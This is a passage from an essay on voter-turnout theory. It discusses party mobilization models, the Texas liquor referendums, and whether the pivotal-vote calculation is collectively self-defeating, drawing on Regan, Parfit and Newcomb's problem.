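| $1,250 | 20% | 20% | 68% | 20 votes |
| $2,000 | 50% | 50% | 88% | 50 votes |
| $10,000 | 90% | 90% | 99.5% | 90 votes |

When the stakes are high, A usually wins by 100 votes to none. A single vote would have been enough, but B usually gives up only because A is so likely to send 100. Levine and Mattozzi prove the same pattern for their full model, in which the smaller party concedes more often and the larger party's average lead grows as a high-value election becomes more important.

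The full model also includes the cost of getting members to vote. Each party sets a norm that everyone whose voting cost is below some level should vote, and members who don't comply face social disapproval. Levine and Mattozzi's example is a mailing from Ted Cruz's 2016 campaign in Iowa that showed recipients their own and their neighbors' voting records. When a party can't tell real excuses from invented ones, disapproval also falls on members who had good reason to stay home.

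Having to punish nonvoters whose excuses can't be checked can favor the smaller party. Suppose two parties have 45,000 and 55,000 members, and within each party voting costs are spread evenly from $0 to $30. To get 30,000 votes, the smaller party needs everyone with a cost of up to $20 to vote, while the larger needs only those with a cost of up to $16.36. If both can check excuses perfectly, the votes cost the smaller party's members $300,000 and the larger party's $245,000. If neither can check them at all, every nonvoter has to face disapproval as unpleasant as the most costly trip the party asks for. That adds $20 for each of the smaller party's 15,000 nonvoters and $16.36 for each of the larger party's 25,000. The totals are then $600,000 and about $655,000, so the smaller party can bid more.

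Levine and Mattozzi find that, in general, the smaller party has the advantage only if excuses are hard to check, the parties are not too unequal and the prize is neither very small nor very large. They suggest this may be why teachers' unions so often defeat the much more numerous parents in US school board elections. They also cite evidence that turnout fell in Switzerland after postal voting made it easier to vote but harder for neighbors to see who had voted. Their model doesn't explain why members disapprove of nonvoters. They assume that disapproving is no burden, and acknowledge that otherwise the puzzle of why people vote would become a puzzle of why they punish nonvoters.

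### Rules that each side can follow

Parties in an all-pay auction have to be unpredictable because each knows exactly how many votes its own plan will produce. If the parties are unsure of their own strength, each may be able to follow a fixed rule instead, and a party whose members want to follow its rule doesn't need an organizer.

Feddersen and Sandroni (2006) developed a model of this kind after finding that Harsanyi's gives utilitarians a fixed number of opponents without explaining why anyone opposes a measure that is best for society. If everybody were a utilitarian and agreed on which candidate was better, the best rule would be for one person to vote, so substantial turnout requires people who disagree.

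In *A Theory of Participation in Elections* (2002), each side has its own view of which candidate should win, and everyone wants to keep society's total cost of voting low. No single vote affects the result. Some people on each side, whom Feddersen and Sandroni call ethical, get satisfaction from doing their part, which means following the rule that would be best by their side's standards, given what the other side does. The rule sets a cutoff. People whose voting cost is below it should vote, and the others should stay home without guilt.

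An example shows how the two rules work together. Suppose 64% of the electorate prefers A and 36% prefers B, and voting costs are spread evenly upward from zero. The share of each side's supporters who are ethical is equally likely to be anything from none to all. As long as neither cutoff is high enough to include everyone, each side's turnout rate among ethical voters is inversely proportional to the square root of the side's size, so the minority's rate is a third higher than the majority's. On average, A still gets four votes for every three B gets, and A wins 62.5% of the time.

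The majority doesn't try to match the minority's effort, because voting would be a heavy burden for its last few voters and would add little to its chance of winning. It also doesn't aim for a bare majority, because it can't tell how many people on either side will do their part. In the model, turnout is highest and the expected margin smallest when the sides are equal in size. As the minority becomes very small, turnout falls toward zero, since a small fraction of a huge majority is enough for a safe lead.

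These rules depend on whom a voter imagines following them. *Does universalization ethics justify participation in large elections?* (Alger, Dierks and Laslier, 2025) describes voters who ask what would happen if others behaved as they do, where the "others" may be everyone or only supporters of the same party.

### The Texas liquor referendums

Coate and Conlin (2004), in *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout*, tested a similar model on local Texas referendums about whether to allow alcohol sales. Towns and precincts usually held these separately from other elections, so people had no other reason to go to the polls that day. The choices were similar from place to place, but turnout ranged from less than 10% to more than 75%.

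In Coate and Conlin's model, people follow the rule that is best for their own side, rather than for society as each side sees it. Suppose each side is expected to have half the voters, give or take 15 percentage points. Everyone gains $10 if their side wins, and voting costs are spread evenly from $0 to $30. Each side weighs a better chance of winning against its members' costs, and its rule is to vote if your cost is below about $13.60, so 45% of people vote. Some of them spend more than the $10 they personally stand to gain, because their votes also help the rest of their side.

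A stable pair of cutoffs doesn't always exist. If one side is expected to be much smaller, it may do better by giving up. The larger side then needs hardly any votes, which gives the smaller side a reason to return. This instability, the same as in the auction, appears when the outcome is too predictable.

The 2002 version of the study covers 363 referendums held between 1976 and 1996 in places with an average of 4,415 adults. Turnout averaged 36%. Coate and Conlin estimated that about 31% of supporters and 42% of opponents voted, because opponents cared more. If the average cost of voting was $15, passing a measure was worth about $7 to the typical supporter and cost the typical opponent about $11. Even with stakes this small, the model explained 54% of the variation in votes for the measures and 49% in votes against them.

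They also compared the group model with two simpler accounts, one in which people vote more when they feel strongly about an issue and another in which they vote more when they expect many others to agree with them. It fitted the data better than either, and both differences were statistically significant.

The referendums were seldom decided by a few votes. The average margin was 25% of the votes cast, or about 400 votes in a place of average size and turnout. Groups that knew each other's strength and wanted only a bare majority would not have produced such margins, but groups that did not know how many people were on each side could have, even if they followed the best available rule. Coate, Conlin and Moro (2008), in *The Performance of the Pivotal-Voter Model in Small-Scale Elections*, also fitted a model to Texas liquor referendums, in which each voter acts separately and out of self-interest.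 The model predicted turnout fairly well, but its margins were smaller on average than the real ones.

A good fit doesn't show that voters were thinking about what was best for their side. Coate and Conlin note that their results are equally consistent with groups deciding collectively which members should vote, and they leave open why citizens would follow such a rule voluntarily. They also estimate that only 39 of the 363 referendums did the towns as a whole more good than harm once the burden of voting was included.

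## Whether predictable defeat shows that a decision rule is irrational

In *Politics as charity*, Shulman (2010) imagines a cheese lover named Jane who votes only to protect her own interests. Dairy farmers have put a tariff increase on the ballot, and it would cost her $20,000. She thinks her vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the result, so voting is worth two cents to her, less than an hour of her time. But if all cheese lovers reason like Jane, the farmers will win even if the cheese lovers outnumber them, and any of the losers could have predicted it.

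One reader replied with a story about two factions. The members of faction A all calculate that voting isn't worthwhile. The members of faction B believe they have a duty to vote, but half of them forget, half of the rest get distracted by television, and half of those left stay home because of rain. B wins with the votes of the remaining eighth of its members. The reader found it hard to see why anyone would call A the rational side.

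### The argument

The objection has four premises:

1. If all the members of a faction follow the pivotal-vote calculation, they all stay home.
2. They then lose to a smaller faction whose members vote from habit or duty.
3. They could have foreseen this, and could have won at a cost well worth paying.
4. A rule is irrational if a group whose members all follow it can foresee that they will end up worse off than if they had all followed some other rule.

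It follows that the pivotal-vote calculation is irrational.

David Marcus makes a shorter version of the argument in the comments on Gelman's post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. He argues that if voting were irrational and all rational people stayed home, the outcome would be worse than if they had voted, so voting must be rational. He compares staying home to littering and shoplifting. He thinks Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan reached the right conclusion by the wrong method, because they relied on a close race, high stakes and concern for others to show something that follows from much weaker assumptions. Gelman replied that their paper is about whether a particular person has good reason to vote in a particular election, and that it doesn't assume voters are rational.

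Marcus's version also counts against voting. In the earlier example of 100 supporters who needed only 41 votes, the outcome was $590 worse when all of them voted than when only 41 did, so voting would be irrational if a worse outcome were enough to make an act irrational. The fourth premise avoids this problem by comparing whole rules, including rules under which only some members vote.

### Whether calculators all stay home

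Suppose faction A has 10,000 members and faction B has 8,000. A win is worth $1,000 to each member of the winning side, and voting costs $10. B's turnout depends partly on the weather, so the forecast is a bell curve centered on 1,000 votes with a standard deviation of 100.

No single vote total for B then has a probability above about 1 in 250. So however many of A's members vote, one more vote has at most that chance of changing the winner and is worth at most $4 to a selfish member. She should stay home whatever she expects the others to do.

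Some defenders of the calculation reply that people who foresaw mass abstention would not all abstain. That is true if both sides stay home, because a single voter could then decide the election. But if the other side has a thousand habitual voters, a lone vote would not change the result. So the first premise is correct for selfish members of A.

Lane (2025), in *Expert Disagreement and the Duty to Vote*, says that by standard decision-theoretic reasoning, citizens are better off doing something other than voting. Barnett, like Edlin and colleagues, rejects this for public-spirited voters, and so rejects the first premise. If A wins, its members gain $10 million and B's members lose $8 million, so a member of A who counts everyone's gains and losses has $2 million at stake. Voting is worth $10 to her if it has a 1 in 200,000 chance of changing the winner.

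People who think the size of a win matters have another reason to reject the premise. If nobody else in A votes, a single vote reduces B's share from 100% to about 99.9%. That does some good if B's representatives moderate their policies in response, though probably not enough to be worth $10 to a selfish voter.

### When everyone does the best available act

But concern for others does not guarantee that A will vote. The philosopher Donald Regan explained why in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), using an example in which two people each decide whether to push a button. The table shows how much good each combination of their choices produces.

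| | The second person pushes | The second person doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| The first person pushes | 10 | 0 |
| The first person doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, each has chosen the best act available, because pushing alone would reduce the total from 6 to 0. But if both had pushed, the total would have been 10. So both people can follow act utilitarianism perfectly and still get a worse result than they could have achieved together.

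The public-spirited members of A can get stuck in the same way. If one of them expects between about 634 and 1,366 others to vote, her own vote has more than a 1 in 200,000 chance of being pivotal and is worth casting. If she is certain that nobody else will vote, her vote is worthless. There are two stable results. In one, about 1,366 members vote and A loses about once in 8,000 elections. In the other, nobody votes, each member is right to stay home given that the others do, and society is nearly $2 million worse off.

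Regan's solution was a different rule, under which each person should find out who else is willing to cooperate and then do her part in the best plan they can carry out together, given how everyone else will behave. The rule works for two people who can talk, but it is harder to follow for 10,000 strangers who don't know which of them are willing to cooperate.

Uncertainty makes the bad result less stable. Suppose a member of A is 95% sure that none of the others will vote, but thinks there is a 5% chance that every turnout among them, from zero to all, is equally likely. The chance that exactly enough of them vote to make her vote pivotal is then 5% of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 200,000, which is just high enough to justify voting. In real elections, people can be much more confident than this that many of their own side will vote. Public-spirited voters are therefore at risk of the bad result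 mainly in small or unusual elections, where everyone expects their side not to vote.

### An experiment on teaching the calculation

The political scientists André Blais and Robert Young tested whether learning the calculation leads people to stay home in "Why Do People Vote? An Experiment in Rationality" (1999). During the 1993 Canadian federal election campaign, they gave some classes of university students, but not others, a ten-minute talk about the calculation and the paradox that so many people vote anyway. The talk lowered turnout by about seven percentage points.

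That would be enough to decide many elections. If two factions of equal size would each have had 60% turnout, and turnout in one fell by seven points, that faction would lose by about 53% to 47%.

But Blais and Young found that the talk mainly weakened students' sense of duty. It had little effect on what they thought about the chance of being decisive, the stakes or the burden of voting, although the calculation implies that it should have worked by changing those views. Some students may have taken the talk as permission to stop feeling obliged to vote. The evidence also comes from students' own reports about one election, and hearing a lecture in class is very different from adopting a rule for life. Since the students heard that voting looks irrational, the experiment can't show how they would have responded to the public-spirited version of the calculation, which might have led more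 of them to vote.

The result modestly supports the objection. Exposure to the selfish version probably keeps some people from voting, but the effect is far smaller than the complete abstention in the story of the two factions.

### Defeats that are not worth avoiding

A foreseeable defeat is not always a mistake. A would need nearly 1,200 votes for a reasonably safe win, which would take about $12,000 worth of its members' time. If winning were worth less than about $1.22 to each member, no number of votes would be worth the time, and A would do better to send nobody and lose. An observer who looked only at the result would see the same thing as when $10 million was at stake, a large faction losing to a small one.

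A defeat can also be bad for the losing side but good overall. If a win for A would cost each member of B $1,500, B would lose $12 million in total while A gained $10 million. A public-spirited member of A should then hope that A loses.

The third premise therefore has to include the value of winning and what it takes to win. Jane's case probably meets this condition. Suppose she belongs to a club of 10,000 cheese lovers, and each member's vote adds the same one in a million chance of defeating the tariff. If they vote as a bloc, they have a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the result. That chance is worth $200 to each of them, which is easily enough to justify an hour's effort for most people, even though their votes would make no difference 99 times out of 100.

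### What a victory is evidence of

The winners in the story of the two factions did not necessarily have the better rule, since losing sides vote too. *Politics as Charity* lists 59.9 million votes for John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election, which he lost. His supporters presumably had much the same mix of habit, duty and calculation as Barack Obama's 69.5 million. Anyone who studied only the winners would credit their methods with a result that had other causes.

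A careful critic can accept this, because the fourth premise compares two possible results for faction A against the same opponents, rather than comparing winners with losers. A loses if all its members stay home and almost certainly wins if enough of them vote.

The comparison between A and B is misleading for a different reason. How well a rule does depends on how many other people follow it and which side they are on. B's members won because hardly anyone opposed them, so their rule had an easier test. If one of B's dutiful voters had been a selfish calculator instead, she would have stayed home, B would still have won, and she would have been $10 better off. If all of B's members had been calculators, B could not have counted on a thousand votes, and A could have won with very few.

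### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The objection resembles the argument that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem must be doing something right, because they leave richer. *the strange philosophy that convinced me to vote* connects the two by presenting evidential decision theory as the view that people should do what is characteristic of those who succeed in situations like theirs.

In the story of the two factions, it matters a great deal which situations count as alike. The table shows what each person gets when nobody in A votes and 1,000 members of B do.

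| | If she votes | If she stays home |
|---|---|---|
| A member of A | −$10 | $0 |
| A member of B | $990 | $1,000 |

Across the whole electorate, the 1,000 people who voted got $990 each, while the 17,000 who stayed home got an average of $412. Voters did better on average only because all of them belonged to the side that won. Within each faction, staying home leaves a person $10 better off. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, people who take one box are richer on average, although taking both always adds $1,000.

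In "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981), Lewis replied that people who took both boxes never had a chance at the million, because the being had reserved the riches for people it expected to choose irrationally. Wolfgang Schwarz takes the same position in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He accepts that people who take one box nearly always end up richer, but still holds that taking both is the rational choice.

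Lewis's reply partly carries over to voting. With the rest of A at home, no member's vote would have won the election, so she could only choose whether to keep her $10 or spend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cooperation between two people who think alike as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign but does not cause the good result. A causal decision theorist would describe a lone vote in A the same way.

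But the complaint that the game is rigged against rational people does not apply to an election. In Newcomb's problem, the being rewards people according to how it expects them to choose. Nobody in an election inspects the voters' reasoning, and A would have lost just as badly if its members had stayed home for any other reason. No member could have won the election by voting, because the others had stayed home for the same reason. Lewis's reply therefore shows that no individual member made a mistake, but it leaves open whether something is wrong with a rule that puts all of them in that position.

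### Rules that fail only when everyone follows them

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit distinguished two ways a theory can directly defeat itself. It is individually self-defeating if someone who successfully follows it thereby achieves the aims it gives her less well than if she had not followed it. It is collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, they thereby cause the aims it gives each person to be achieved less well than if nobody had followed it.

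The calculation is collectively self-defeating for selfish members of A. If all of them follow it, each gets nothing, whereas if all of them vote, each gets about $990. It is not individually self-defeating, because a member who follows it saves $10.

Parfit argued that collective self-defeat is no objection to self-interest as a theory of individual rationality. Such a theory tells each person how to serve her own aims, and each member of A did that as well as she could, given what the others did. Selfish people in a prisoner's dilemma have a problem, but none of them need have miscalculated. A moral theory is different, because people are supposed to follow it together. Parfit thought that such a theory needs revision if everyone following it makes things worse by its own standards.

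On this view, the fourth premise is plausible for moral rules but false for rules of individual rationality. Skeptics who say that voting is pointless for selfish people can therefore accept the first three premises but reject the fourth. Rule utilitarians such as Harsanyi can accept the fourth as a claim about morality, because they judge a rule by what happens when all of its followers use it.

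A business example suggests that the two kinds of rationality can diverge, although some critics reply that they can't do so easily because a group's losses fall on its members. A factory spends $1,000 a week on a machine and $5 on materials for each item it makes. A salesperson who can get only $6 for an item should take it, because the sale brings in $1 more than the materials cost. If the factory sells 100 items a week at that price, it takes in $600, spends $1,500 and loses $900, even though the salesperson was right that selling at $6 was better than not selling. The manager's job is to set a minimum price, which has to be at least $15 for the factory to break even on 100 items.

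### Changing the situation

Members of A who calculate as individuals can likewise look for an arrangement that makes voting worthwhile. Suppose they draft a contract under which a lottery will pick 1,400 of them to vote, and anyone picked who stays home must pay $20. The contract takes effect only if all 10,000 members sign. If everyone else has signed, a member's signature changes certain defeat into almost certain victory. Signing is then worth nearly $1,000 to her, and her expected cost of voting is $1.40, so she should sign, by the same causal reasoning that kept her home on election day.

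But a single stubborn or forgetful member could block the contract if everyone had to sign it. If it required only 5,000 signatures, more people than that might be willing to sign, and each could try to leave the signing to others. Parties therefore tend to rely on social pressure and campaigning.

*Politics as Charity* cites Donald Green and Alan Gerber's *Get Out the Vote*, which reviews dozens of experiments and estimates that canvassers produce one extra vote for every 14 people they contact at home, at a cost of $29 per vote. Shulman warns that journals tend to publish the more impressive results, and that the true cost could easily be over $1,000. At $29 per vote, A could buy 1,400 votes for about $41,000, or $4 per member. At $1,000, they would cost $1.4 million, or $140 per member, which is still much less than the $1,000 each member would gain.

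Raising the money creates the same problem again, because each member would prefer that the others paid. The experiments also measured ordinary people, many of whom respond to a reminder or a friendly conversation. Strict calculators would still stay home after a canvasser's visit, because it changes neither the chance that their vote is pivotal nor the trouble of casting it. If A solves its problem through campaigning, that is partly because its members are not the strict calculators described in the story.

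### Deciding for everyone who reasons alike

Evidential and logical decision theorists generally accept the argument as a criticism of the causal calculation. *'Rationality' of voting in elections* presents the logical view and adds a complaint about responsibility: if an election is decided by three votes and no single vote made a difference, "where do election results even come from?"

A causal theorist can answer that the results come from all the votes together. Removing any one vote would not have changed them, but removing three would have. The pivotal-vote calculation measures the effect of changing one vote and does not divide responsibility among voters. It also does not imply that votes in such an election had no value when people cast them, because nobody knew the margin in advance.

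The logical theory is more plausible in the case of A's defeat. If all 10,000 members reason the same way and know it, they are choosing one policy for the whole faction. The best policy is for each to vote with a probability of about 14%, which produces about 1,430 votes on average and makes defeat very unlikely. Each member's expected cost is $1.40, the same as under the contract, but this policy doesn't require anyone to sign one.

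Supporters of the theory have argued about a harder case, in which most citizens decide this way and the rest vote in unison for bad policies. Some thought the majority should still not vote, because time spent persuading others would have more effect. Others replied that people who vote in unison can't be persuaded, and that more open-minded voters already lean somewhat toward good policies, so the majority needs fewer votes to win. The canvassing estimate also weakens the case for persuasion. At the assumed staff wage of $16 an hour, the $29 cost of each extra vote pays for about 1.8 hours of work, which is longer than most people need to vote.

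All of this depends on how many people reason alike. Suppose only some members of A are logical decision theorists, and the others will stay home whatever happens. Voting costs each theorist $10 for a $1,000 prize, so voting together is worthwhile only if it gives them at least a 1% chance of winning. If B is forecast to cast 1,000 votes, that takes about 767 theorists. A smaller group should stay home, as the causal calculation recommends.

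A group of 800 should vote, since its chance of winning, about 2.3%, is worth $23 to each member. It will still lose about 98 times out of 100, and its members can predict that before they vote.
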